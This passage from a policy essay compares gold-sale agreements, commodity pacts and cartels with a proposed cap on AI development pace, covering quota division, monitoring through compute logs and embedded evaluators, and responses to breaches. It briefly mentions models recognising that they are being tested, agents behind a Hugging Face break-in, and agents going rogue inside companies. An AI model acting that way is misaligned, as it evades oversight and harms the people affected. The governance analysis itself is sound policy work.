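- With shares by past output, Elm gets nothing. If quotas are tradable, it can buy 20 units for at least $200 million.
- In an auction, Elm bids on the same terms as the others and pushes up the price, but it needs the cash before it has much to sell.
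- With a common limit per model, Elm can immediately build a model as large as anyone else's.

Elm can also decline to sign, without penalty, because the cap is voluntary. The gold agreements never faced this problem, because their newcomers joined when they adopted the euro and had little gold to sell. A new AI developer may be the most ambitious of all, especially if it hires researchers who left the signatories because they disliked the cap.

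A workable compromise for research compute would first divide the ceiling by past output, so that the leader signs, and then move gradually towards equal shares, so that the others have a reason to stay. Halfway through that shift, Alder would have 37.5 units, Birch 27.5, Cedar 20 and Dogwood 15. The signatories could keep a few units in reserve for newcomers. They would need an exemption from competition law before they discussed such numbers. A waiting time between models avoids the problem of division, because every developer can wait the same number of days.

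## Seeing whether the signatories comply

However signatories divide a ceiling, each needs a way to check whether the others are keeping to it. The central banks needed little new monitoring because their published accounts already showed most of what they had promised to limit. AI developers would start with much less published information.

### How a gold sale became public

The ECB publishes a weekly balance sheet for the Eurosystem, which is the ECB plus the national central banks of the euro countries. The first item is "gold and gold receivables", and the ECB explains any change to it in a short note.

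In the week ending Friday 22 March 2002, one of these central banks sold 5.1 tonnes of gold for commemorative coins. It recorded the sale in its own books and sent its figures to the ECB, which combined them with those of the other banks. The following Tuesday, according to Central Banking's *ECB gold reserves*, the ECB announced that the sale had reduced the gold item by €55 million to €126.8 billion and was consistent with the 1999 agreement. The public therefore learned of the sale within about a week. Readers could also check the tonnage against the euro figure, since together they imply a price of about €335 an ounce, close to the market price at the time.

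The ECB did not name the seller. To identify it, observers had to wait a few weeks for the reserve figures that many countries publish monthly under IMF standards, then look for a country whose gold had fallen by 5.1 tonnes. The IMF compiles these figures in one dataset. The seller's annual accounts, which outside auditors check, came out later.

Some notes gave the value of gold sales in euros but not the weight. The ECB's *Consolidated financial statement of the Eurosystem as at 9 December 2005* attributes a fall of €138 million to sales by two unnamed central banks, roughly 10 tonnes at that week's gold price. Three weeks later the gold item rose by €15.7 billion even though one bank had sold gold, because the ECB revalues its gold at the end of each quarter. Without the note in the ECB's *Consolidated financial statement of the Eurosystem as at 30 December 2005* (2006), nobody could have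 spotted that sale in the total. In weeks without a revaluation, even very small changes were visible. Reuters' *Gold Holdings of Euro Zone Central Banks Down* reported a fall of €4 million in August 2011, about a tenth of a tonne, from a total of €363 billion.

The ECB was more open about its own sales, announcing its plans for the coming months as well as what it had already sold. On 31 March 2005 it said that it had finished selling 47 tonnes and did not intend to sell more before the agreement's first year ended in September (Central Banking, *ECB reveals gold sales; no more planned before Sep*, 2005). It made a similar announcement about 57 tonnes exactly a year later (Central Banking, *ECB has sold 57 tons of gold*, 2006).

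Sweden, Switzerland and Britain were outside the Eurosystem and published their own figures. Observers could add these to the Eurosystem's figures and compare the group's total sales with the ceiling, but they could not check individual quotas, which the signatories never fully published.

None of the four published texts mentions inspectors or gives the Bank for International Settlements a monitoring role, and nobody visited vaults to count bars under the agreement. But the Bank traded gold for central banks, and Switzerland used it as an agent for its first sales in 2000, so it probably knew about some sales before the public did.

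The signatories got most of their monitoring from accounts that they had to produce anyway. An ECB guideline sets the content and format of the weekly balance sheet, according to the Banque de France's *Consolidated financial statement of the Eurosystem as at 4 April 2025* (2025). The balance sheet still reports gold sales now that the agreement has lapsed. The ECB's *Consolidated financial statement of the Eurosystem as at 1 May 2026* (2026), for example, shows a sale of €99 million by one central bank.

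### Gold on loan

The monitoring worked much worse for lending than for sales. The weekly statement combined gold and gold receivables, which are claims to gold that the central bank has lent, in a single item. If a central bank lends 10 tonnes, its gold falls by 10 tonnes and its receivables rise by 10, so the total does not change. The statement could therefore show a sale of 0.1 tonnes but would not show a loan of 10 tonnes, although the borrower could sell that gold on the same market.

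The IMF's statistics had a similar gap. Takeda (2006), in *Treatment of Gold Swaps and Gold Deposits (Loans)*, explains that a central bank may keep lent gold in its reported reserves if it can get the gold back on demand. If the borrower sells the gold to a second central bank, both banks report it, and 10 tonnes are counted as 20. If the borrower sells it to a jeweller, the gold has reached a private buyer, but the lender's reported reserves don't change.

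In 1999, an IMF committee paper found no consensus on how to record gold loans. Takeda proposed stricter treatment of gold swaps, in which a central bank exchanges gold for cash and promises to buy it back, but would have left the rule on loans unchanged. The fee for borrowing gold gave traders a hint of how much central banks were lending, because it tends to rise when they lend less. Traders had to trust the signatories for the actual tonnage, however, and it was the signatories who supplied the figure of about 2,119 tonnes for September 1999.

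### How long a breach can stay hidden

Breaking the agreement is more attractive when the other signatories take longer to notice. In the earlier repeated game, we assumed that they respond one period after a breach. The payoffs in that game were R for mutual restraint, T for breaking away and P for racing, and the next period had a weight of w.

Suppose instead that the breach goes unseen for k periods. The developer collects T in each of them and P afterwards, which is worth

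T(1 − wᵏ)/(1 − w) + wᵏP/(1 − w).

Holding back is still worth R/(1 − w). Multiplying both by (1 − w) shows that restraint pays if R ≥ (1 − wᵏ)T + wᵏP, or equivalently

w ≥ ((T − R)/(T − P))^(1/k).

With the earlier payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction inside the brackets is 0.5.

| Periods before the others notice (k) | Weight needed on the next period |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
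| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

The same formula gives the longest delay in noticing a breach that an agreement can survive. If a period is a month and a developer gives the next month a weight of 0.9, it will hold back as long as the others would notice a breach within six months. At a weight of 0.8, they would have to notice within three. A central bank that gives the next *year* a weight of 0.95 would hold back on the same payoffs even if a breach could go unnoticed for 13 years. This may partly explain why the gold agreement could tolerate such poor information about lending.

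Irregular checks work slightly better than a fixed delay of the same average length, because a developer that breaches the cap risks discovery straight away. If the others have a 25 percent chance of noticing the breach in each period, they take four periods on average to notice it, and the required weight is 0.80, compared with 0.84 for a fixed four-period delay.

The formula makes AI agreements look easier to sustain than they may be, because it treats the developer as falling back to P after discovery. Several hidden months of faster research could instead leave the developer with a lasting lead.

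### What developers report about themselves

The least intrusive way to monitor a cap is to let each company publish its own figures. This exposes little confidential information, since the company chooses what to release, but outsiders can detect only what the company measures and is willing to admit.

Even a candid company can publish figures that are hard to use. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It did not offer a better figure that a rival could use.

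The evaluation nonprofit METR has checked several of Anthropic's reports about itself. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR criticised the small sample and wording of a staff survey that formed part of the evidence, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed with the company's conclusion, but only because better evidence had appeared since. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the company's report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

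The next report, in August, came closer to the kind of claim a cap would require. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, called that more likely too high than too low, and then said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but METR judged that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration. Under a cap of 2, a developer at 1.97 would have good reason to write the same sentence, and its rivals would have no way to tell how close it was to the cap.

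Self-reports also tend to be slow. Anthropic's two risk reports were six months apart, long enough to strain an agreement between impatient developers.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk about verifying "pacing commitments", because companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could prove false. This is a good objection to auditing promises such as "adequate safety". A numerical cap would partly address it, because an auditor could test whether a company used less than a given amount of compute on capabilities research last quarter, provided that the signatories had defined capabilities research.

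### Notice before a training run

A developer could also tell the others, or a government, about a large training run before it starts. Sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their models before and during training. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what they might disclose beforehand, including the run's start and end dates, the expected compute, the training data, the expected capability, and the location, ownership and power of the computing clusters.

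He points out that these items constrain one another. Researchers know roughly how capability grows with compute and data, so a false figure for one item is likely to conflict with the rest. Suppose a company announces a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, each able to sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run could use about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company had declared 10²⁶, which the chips could complete in about 30 days, the other signatories could ask why the run would take 90.

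Advance notice is the only one of these methods that can reveal a problem before training starts. But it doesn't help if a company hides an entire run, and it works poorly for reinforcement learning, which a developer may add in small steps over many months.

Disclosure would give rivals a moderate amount of sensitive information. Start and end dates would help them guess when a model will come out, and compute figures would help them estimate what it cost. Belfield suggests publishing what is safe to publish and giving the rest to trusted bodies such as the company's home government. He argues that disclosure to the public or a government should not raise competition concerns, unlike private exchanges among a few rivals. That argument matters more now that consumers have sued four developers over public statements alone. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for similar reports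 to the American government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Chips and data centres

Suppliers can provide a check that does not depend on the developer's honesty. A chip maker knows how many chips it has sold and to whom, often months before they are used. A cloud provider knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long. With those figures, an outside body could calculate the most computing a developer could have done.

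This upper limit would catch a company that was building a large undeclared data centre, but it would be much less useful for detecting misuse of chips everyone knew about. The 100,000 chips in the example could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. If the company's quota for capabilities research were 3 × 10²⁶, it could stay within the quota and use the remaining capacity to serve customers, or it could use about four times its quota for research.

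A data centre operator can narrow down what chips are being used for without reading any data. Pretraining usually keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, with heavy traffic between them and fairly steady power use. Serving customers takes smaller groups of chips, and demand changes with the time of day. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends much of the time generating attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers.

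A more technical proposal is for the developer to keep a detailed log of what its chips did. The developer regularly saves the model's parameters and records which data it used between saves. An inspector picks some of the intervals between saves at random, repeats the computation on a trusted machine and compares the results. If 5 percent of the intervals are falsely recorded, checking 60 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The inspector also needs to know how many chips there are, because a developer could accurately log the work of half of them and leave out the rest.

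Supplier records could arrive monthly, and logs could be available within days. How much confidential information they reveal depends heavily on who receives them. Google develops its own models, designs its own chips and rents some of them to Anthropic, so it could learn a good deal about a rival if cloud providers had to report to the other signatories. A neutral body could collect the records and release only totals. Repeating computations is more sensitive because it exposes the model's parameters, so the inspector would probably have to work inside the developer's secure facility.

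None of this would have revealed the most important recent change at Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had concluded the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and had confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. A record of chips can verify a cap on compute, but somebody has to look inside the company to see how quickly its methods are improving.

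### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's September plan, work inside the company with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the older practice of testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo sells such services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face break-in supports it, because the agents responsible were not in a released product.

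The best example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models.

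Two weeks before this work ended, Anthropic announced broader terms. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the company gave six METR staff hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and it would have no veto over publishing their risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

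METR's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Scores on the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, though the team was not unanimous.

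If Anthropic had signed a cap of 1.5 times its old pace, METR's central estimate would put the company well over the limit, but 1.3 times would be within it. Even six researchers working in its offices might be unable to prove a breach. METR was much surer about compute, which is easier to count. This is another reason to base a cap on compute or waiting times, because an evaluator can then check a log or a date instead of estimating a trend.

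The assessment also came close to testing a ceiling on research compute. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic was free to do so because it had invited METR in. Under a cap, signatories would have to give up the right to cancel a check once it had begun, because the others would reasonably suspect that a signatory that cancelled was exceeding the cap.

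Embedded evaluators can notice some things as they happen, but a careful assessment takes time. METR published its assessment on 5 November, twelve weeks after starting it. If each check took three months and the game's periods were months, a developer would need to give the next month a weight of about 0.79 to hold back. The faster progress dated back to about October 2025, so readers outside the company learned of it about thirteen months late. A breach hidden for that long would raise the required weight to 0.95.

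### What rivals can learn from a redacted report

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep secret any details that might help competitors speed up. The redactions covered important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

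A rival therefore learns METR's answer, its range of uncertainty and the general nature of the missing evidence, but cannot repeat the main analysis or tell whether it would have reached the same answer. Even full disclosure might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. But a rival that thought METR was too lenient could at least have disputed its interpretation if it had seen the evidence.

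The company's reason has some merit. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, a description of how Anthropic became more efficient could save a competitor months of work, and publishing it would defeat the purpose of a cap. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. The same argument would also justify redacting evidence of a breach, especially if the company had used a new method to exceed its limit.

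Anthropic had not always redacted so much. It had the right to veto publication of an October review of another part of its August risk report, but it neither vetoed nor redacted anything, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review relied only on the internal version of the risk report. Evaluators who are given more confidential information will probably have to omit more from what they publish.

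Evaluators can still publicly disagree with the company they evaluate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

One solution is for all signatories to admit the same evaluator. It would see each company's evidence in full and tell the others only whether the company was within its limit, how confident it was in that finding, and whether anyone had obstructed its work. METR has some experience of working across companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and notes any redactions that affected its conclusions. The pilot examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside these companies,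 which is less commercially sensitive than how fast they were improving their models.

Each signatory would then have to trust the evaluator's judgement and independence. METR takes no payment for assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. It disclosed that one member of its Anthropic team had discussed a role with the company, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A cap agreement could reduce that pressure by guaranteeing access for a fixed term and preventing the company under review from choosing its evaluator.

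A shared evaluator would also attract thieves. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and ran up a large bill, and that others probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation that held notes on four leading developers' methods would need security at least as good as theirs, or would have to leave those notes on the developers' own computers.

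Access is also uneven. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research and METR, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. If one signatory opens its research records and another allows access only to selected projects, the more open company gives up more secrecy and learns less in return.

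The AI Futures Project has proposed going much further in its plan for a US-China agreement. Under its proposal for "total research transparency", anyone could see almost anything that any AI researcher could see, and run the same experiments (Cotra 2026, *Total research transparency would be nice*). Redaction would no longer be a problem, and rivals could discover many breaches within days. But every participant could also copy the leader's methods immediately. Companies in a voluntary cap would be unlikely to accept that unless they were confident that nobody could use what they had learned to leave the agreement and race ahead.

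## Responding when a signatory exceeds its limit

None of the four gold agreements contains a penalty or a complaints procedure for a central bank that sold too much. Developers could also leave penalties out of an AI cap, but they would need another effective way to keep signatories within their limits, as the central banks had.

### What the central banks had instead of penalties

Most signatories did not want to sell more gold, so they needed no threat to stop them. The few that did had other reasons to respect the ceiling.

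Twelve of the fifteen original signatories belonged to the Eurosystem, where the ECB already had to approve larger reserve transactions. A euro-area central bank that sold without approval would have broken Eurosystem rules, and the ECB could have taken it to the EU's Court of Justice. The ECB had no such power over Britain or Switzerland, which made about three quarters of the sales under the first agreement.

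The governors also met often. Those of the euro countries served on the ECB's Governing Council, which met every two weeks in 1999, and governors from many countries gather at the BIS in Basel about every two months. A governor whose bank had broken the agreement would soon have had to explain it to people whose help the bank might need in the next financial crisis. The bank's reputation with traders mattered too, because central banks influence markets partly through promises. Traders who saw a bank break its promise about gold might doubt what it said about inflation.

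A bank that openly exceeded its limit also risked a loss on its remaining gold. If traders had taken the breach to mean that the agreement was collapsing, the price would have dropped. This was a weak deterrent for a bank with little gold left.

AI developers have weaker versions of most of these restraints. No shared institution approves their training runs, and competition law prevents their executives from meeting as freely. A developer that exceeded a cap to release a better model would probably gain customers. Employees may be the best substitute for these restraints. Many of them signed the July statement on pacing, and if a developer broke its word, its researchers could leave for a rival or talk to journalists.

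### The extra tonnes of 2002–03

The signatories once sold noticeably more than their annual figure, exceeding it by 18 tonnes, worth about $200 million at the time, in the fourth year of the first agreement. They made up for this in the fifth year, so they evidently treated the five-year total as the real limit and the annual figure as a guide.

This was a mild test at most. The signatories had promised a "concerted programme" of sales, so they could have planned a heavy fourth year and a light fifth from the start. If so, the lower sales in the fifth year were not a response to the heavy fourth, and we can't infer from them how the signatories would have treated a bank that refused to cut back.

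An AI cap could likewise combine a flexible annual figure with a strict total, which would avoid quarrels over small measurement errors. But offsetting an excess with lower use later would work less well for compute than for gold. If a central bank sells an extra tonne early and holds one back later, the two roughly cancel out, but a developer that uses extra compute early gets a better model that it can keep using.

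### Four agreements under greater strain

The London Gold Pool was nearly the reverse of the Washington Agreement, because its members sold gold to hold the price down. The World Gold Council's *Historic Gold Agreements* describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement". From late 1961, the United States and seven European countries sold gold when the London price rose above the official $35 an ounce and bought it when the price fell. They started with $270 million of gold, about 240 tonnes, and the United States supplied half.

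The pool worked for about six years. But inflation in the United States, partly due to spending on the Vietnam War, made $35 look too low. Anyone who bought gold from the pool at that price risked little and would gain a lot if the pool collapsed. France stopped contributing in June 1967, and Britain's 14.3 percent devaluation of the pound that November started a rush to buy. On 15 March 1968 the London market closed for two weeks, and the central banks stopped supplying gold to private buyers. A penalty for France would hardly have saved the pool, because the remaining members would still have been selling gold too cheaply to buyers who expected them to run out.

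The International Tin Agreement, which first took effect in 1956, was a binding treaty between producing and consuming countries. Its council in London bought tin when the price was low, sold it when the price was high, and could limit members' exports. When demand fell in the early 1980s, the council cut permitted exports by more than a third and bought large amounts of tin with borrowed money. The high price encouraged Brazil, which was not a member, to expand its mines, and smugglers carried tin out of member countries.

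On 24 October 1985 the International Tin Council ran out of money. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin, and the price roughly halved. Banks and metal brokers that had lost hundreds of millions of pounds sued the member governments, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the governments were not liable for the council's debts.

The International Coffee Agreement, also a treaty, was better enforced because the importing countries helped police the exporters' quotas. Each shipment needed a certificate, which customs officers in member countries checked. In the 1980s the members aimed to keep the price between $1.20 and $1.40 a pound, cutting quotas in steps as the price fell and suspending them when it rose far enough.

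But exporters could sell unlimited amounts to countries outside the agreement, often much more cheaply, and some of that coffee reached member countries with false papers. Drinkers also increasingly preferred the mild coffees of Central America, while the quotas still reflected older patterns of trade. Brazil, which held about 30 percent of the total quota, refused to give up any of its share. The members could not agree on a new division and suspended the quotas in July 1989. The price fell by about half within months.

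Cheating was a secondary problem in all of these failures. In OPEC it is routine, and yet the organisation has survived. Colgan, in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), compared the quotas that OPEC began to assign in 1982 with monthly production estimates from the US government. Up to 2009, the nine principal members together exceeded their quotas 96 percent of the time. Algeria exceeded its own in every month, and even Iran, the most compliant, did so in 72 percent of them. The average excess was 10 percent, or 1.8 million barrels a day, more than Libya's entire output in 2009. (Another economist put it at only 4 percent for a different period.)

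OPEC might expect this and set its quotas low to allow for it, so Colgan also tested whether production followed the quotas. Changes in the quotas explained at most 1.8 percent of the monthly variation in the group's output. Countries' production grew about as fast in the five years after they joined as in the five years before. Colgan then compared how quickly 42 oil-producing countries used up their reserves. OPEC members did so more slowly, but the difference stopped being statistically significant once he allowed for other influences, such as reserves per person and the risk to investors.

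Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that OPEC membership might lead a country to invest less in oil production, and so to neglect its investment climate. Colgan's method would then attribute OPEC's effect to the investment climate. Levi also warned against treating a statistically insignificant effect as no effect. Colgan's figures lend this warning some support. Members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6 percent less than his model predicted, a shortfall of about 2 percent of the world market. He considers that too little to have a major impact on prices. But if oil demand falls by only 1 percent when the price rises by 10 percent, a 2 percent cut in supply raises the price by about 20 percent until other producers respond. Colgan's evidence that members ignore their quotas is convincing, but his case that OPEC has no effect is less so.

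OPEC cannot fine its members, but Saudi Arabia has sometimes punished them for exceeding their quotas. In the early 1980s it cut its own production to support the price while others produced more than they had agreed. In 1985 it raised production sharply, and the price fell from nearly $30 a barrel to about $10. The punishment hurt everyone, including Saudi Arabia, and the other members complied only briefly with the new quotas they accepted in 1986.

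Colgan thinks OPEC lasts because it brings its members prestige, and he finds that members receive more ambassadors from other states. AI developers might similarly value the prestige of signing a cap, whether or not they keep to it.

### What ends private cartels

Governments join agreements like OPEC for political reasons as well as profit, so private cartels show more clearly why limits among companies break down. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed a wide range of studies and found that many cartels break up in less than a year while others last for decades. New competitors and disputes over the terms ended cartels more often than cheating did.

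In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The average cartel lasted 8.1 years and the median one 7. Very short-lived cartels probably escape prosecutors' notice, so these figures may be too high. Cheating was the main cause of the breakup in only six cases, and those cartels had lasted 7.7 years on average. Outside competition could end a cartel much more abruptly. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3 percent to 48 percent between 1991 and 1993, and the cartel's members abandoned it the following year.

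About a third of the cartels had a plan for compensating members when sales differed from the agreed shares. These cartels were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to break up. The economists conclude, "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." This doesn't prove that retaliation destroys cartels, since cartels with the most cheating also have the most to punish. But it suggests that a cap should have a way of correcting an excess before anyone retaliates.

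Almost 80 percent of the cartels ended when competition authorities acted, often after a member had confessed. The American and European authorities offer immunity to the first company to confess, so a dissatisfied member can leave safely. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, confessed to a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, that no longer had much effect on prices. It did not mention its much more successful cartel in another chemical, for which the European Commission later fined it. An AI cap without an exemption from competition law would have the same weakness, because a developer that wanted to race could report the agreement and leave its rivals to face the penalties.

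The 2010 study also found that companies close to bankruptcy were too impatient to maintain a cartel, though changes in market interest rates made no difference to stable ones. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow later studied more than 500 cartels that the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They found that these cartels broke up more often when real interest rates were high. Either way, a developer that urgently needs money is a risky partner in a cap.

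### Early signs of breakdown

Each of these agreements showed signs of strain that would have a counterpart in an AI cap.

| Agreement | Sign of strain | What to watch for in an AI cap |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Pool | France stopped contributing nine months before the end | A leading developer stops taking part in meetings or inspections |
| Tin | Brazil's output grew outside the agreement | A developer outside the cap closes the gap with the signatories |
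| Coffee | Exporters fought over shares and sold cheaply to non-members | Quota disputes drag on, or research moves to partners that have not signed |
| OPEC | Overproduction became normal and usually drew no response | Signatories report small excesses every quarter and nobody objects |
| Private cartels | A member came close to bankruptcy | A signatory has to raise money quickly |

None of these signs is conclusive. OPEC has survived overproduction for more than forty years, though largely by giving up on strict limits. Britain left the gold agreement in 2004, much as France had left the London Gold Pool, but its departure was harmless because it had finished selling. When a developer withdraws from a cap, the others should first find out whether it plans to use more than its old quota.

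### How AI companies have kept their promises

Developers have made several voluntary safety promises since 2023. The results give some idea of how they would treat an output cap, although none of the promises was one.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including testing models before release and protecting their parameters from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average was 52 percent overall and 17 percent for protecting model parameters. The study measures disclosure as much as conduct, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. This distinction matters less for a cap, because restraint that the other signatories could not see would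 be of little use to them.

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The text includes no penalty, and companies may change their approach if they publicly explain why.

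Four more companies later joined the sixteen that had signed the commitments in Seoul, making twenty. By December 2025, only twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The six original signatories without one were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Eight of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting development, as the companies had promised in Seoul. The eight included those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not xAI's.

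Two months later, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that since 2023 the policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires the company to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish nonbinding safety goals.

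Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies had not shown that it was high. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And a company acting alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

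Competition also played a part. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement reported by Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

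This was technically not a breach, because Anthropic changed the policy openly and before the policy required it to pause. But a promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes expensive gives its rivals little assurance. A joint cap would at least require the others to consent to a change. Anthropic's reasons also support defining such a cap in units that are easier to count than dangerous capabilities, and applying it to every leading developer at once.

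The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) was harsher. On 18 November, the nonprofit led a public statement that accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the organisers also cited the February decision. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners.

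The day after the statement appeared, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors might have paid even more without the criticism, but it clearly did little damage. A bad reputation among experts is a weak financial penalty for a developer whose shares are in such demand.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but later paused anyway. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But Anthropic can end that pause whenever it likes, and a rival deciding whether to slow down would need to know that it won't.

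### Which responses would help

The mildest response to a breach is to publish it. An evaluator could announce that a signatory had exceeded its limit, and by how much, without revealing its methods. Publication works best against a company that depends on the goodwill of its staff or regulators. It can also have legal consequences, since a listed company that falsely tells investors it is keeping to a cap may face a fraud suit.

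California's SB 53 offers a more direct route. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer might make its quota legally enforceable by including it in the framework. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for these companies, and a developer can amend its framework, though it would have to do so publicly.

The signatories could also make the offender repay the excess from its next quota. Suppose that it gives next year's compute a weight of w relative to this year's, that the others discover an excess with probability q, and that it must give up m units for each extra unit it used. Exceeding the limit does not pay if

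m ≥ 1/(qw).

If the other signatories discover half of all excesses and w is 0.8, the offender must repay 2.5 units for each unit over its limit. If they discover 90 percent and w is 0.9, about 1.2 units is enough. Better monitoring therefore allows milder penalties, which a signatory is more likely to accept. The formula fails if the developer can use its extra compute to gain a lasting lead, or if it would rather leave the agreement than repay.

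A stronger response is to let the other signatories match the excess. In the earlier example of four developers sharing 100 units, suppose Alder uses 55 units instead of 50. If the others also exceed their quotas by 10 percent, the total rises to 110 instead of 105. Matching removes Alder's relative advantage but doubles the overshoot, so signatories should allow it only after repayment has failed, and only for a fixed period.

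Suspending everyone's limits would be much worse. In the repeated game, the threat of a permanent race makes restraint worthwhile, but the threat is useful only if nobody has to carry it out. With no limits, the four developers would use the 200 units they originally wanted, and the public, which had broken no agreement, would bear part of the added danger.

False alarms would make this likely to happen by accident. If an evaluator checks four developers every quarter and wrongly reports a breach in 5 percent of checks, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 56 percent. A cap that ended at the first reported breach would probably not survive its first year even if everyone complied. Informal retaliation, in which developers quietly speed up because they suspect a rival, can also start by mistake and is harder to stop.

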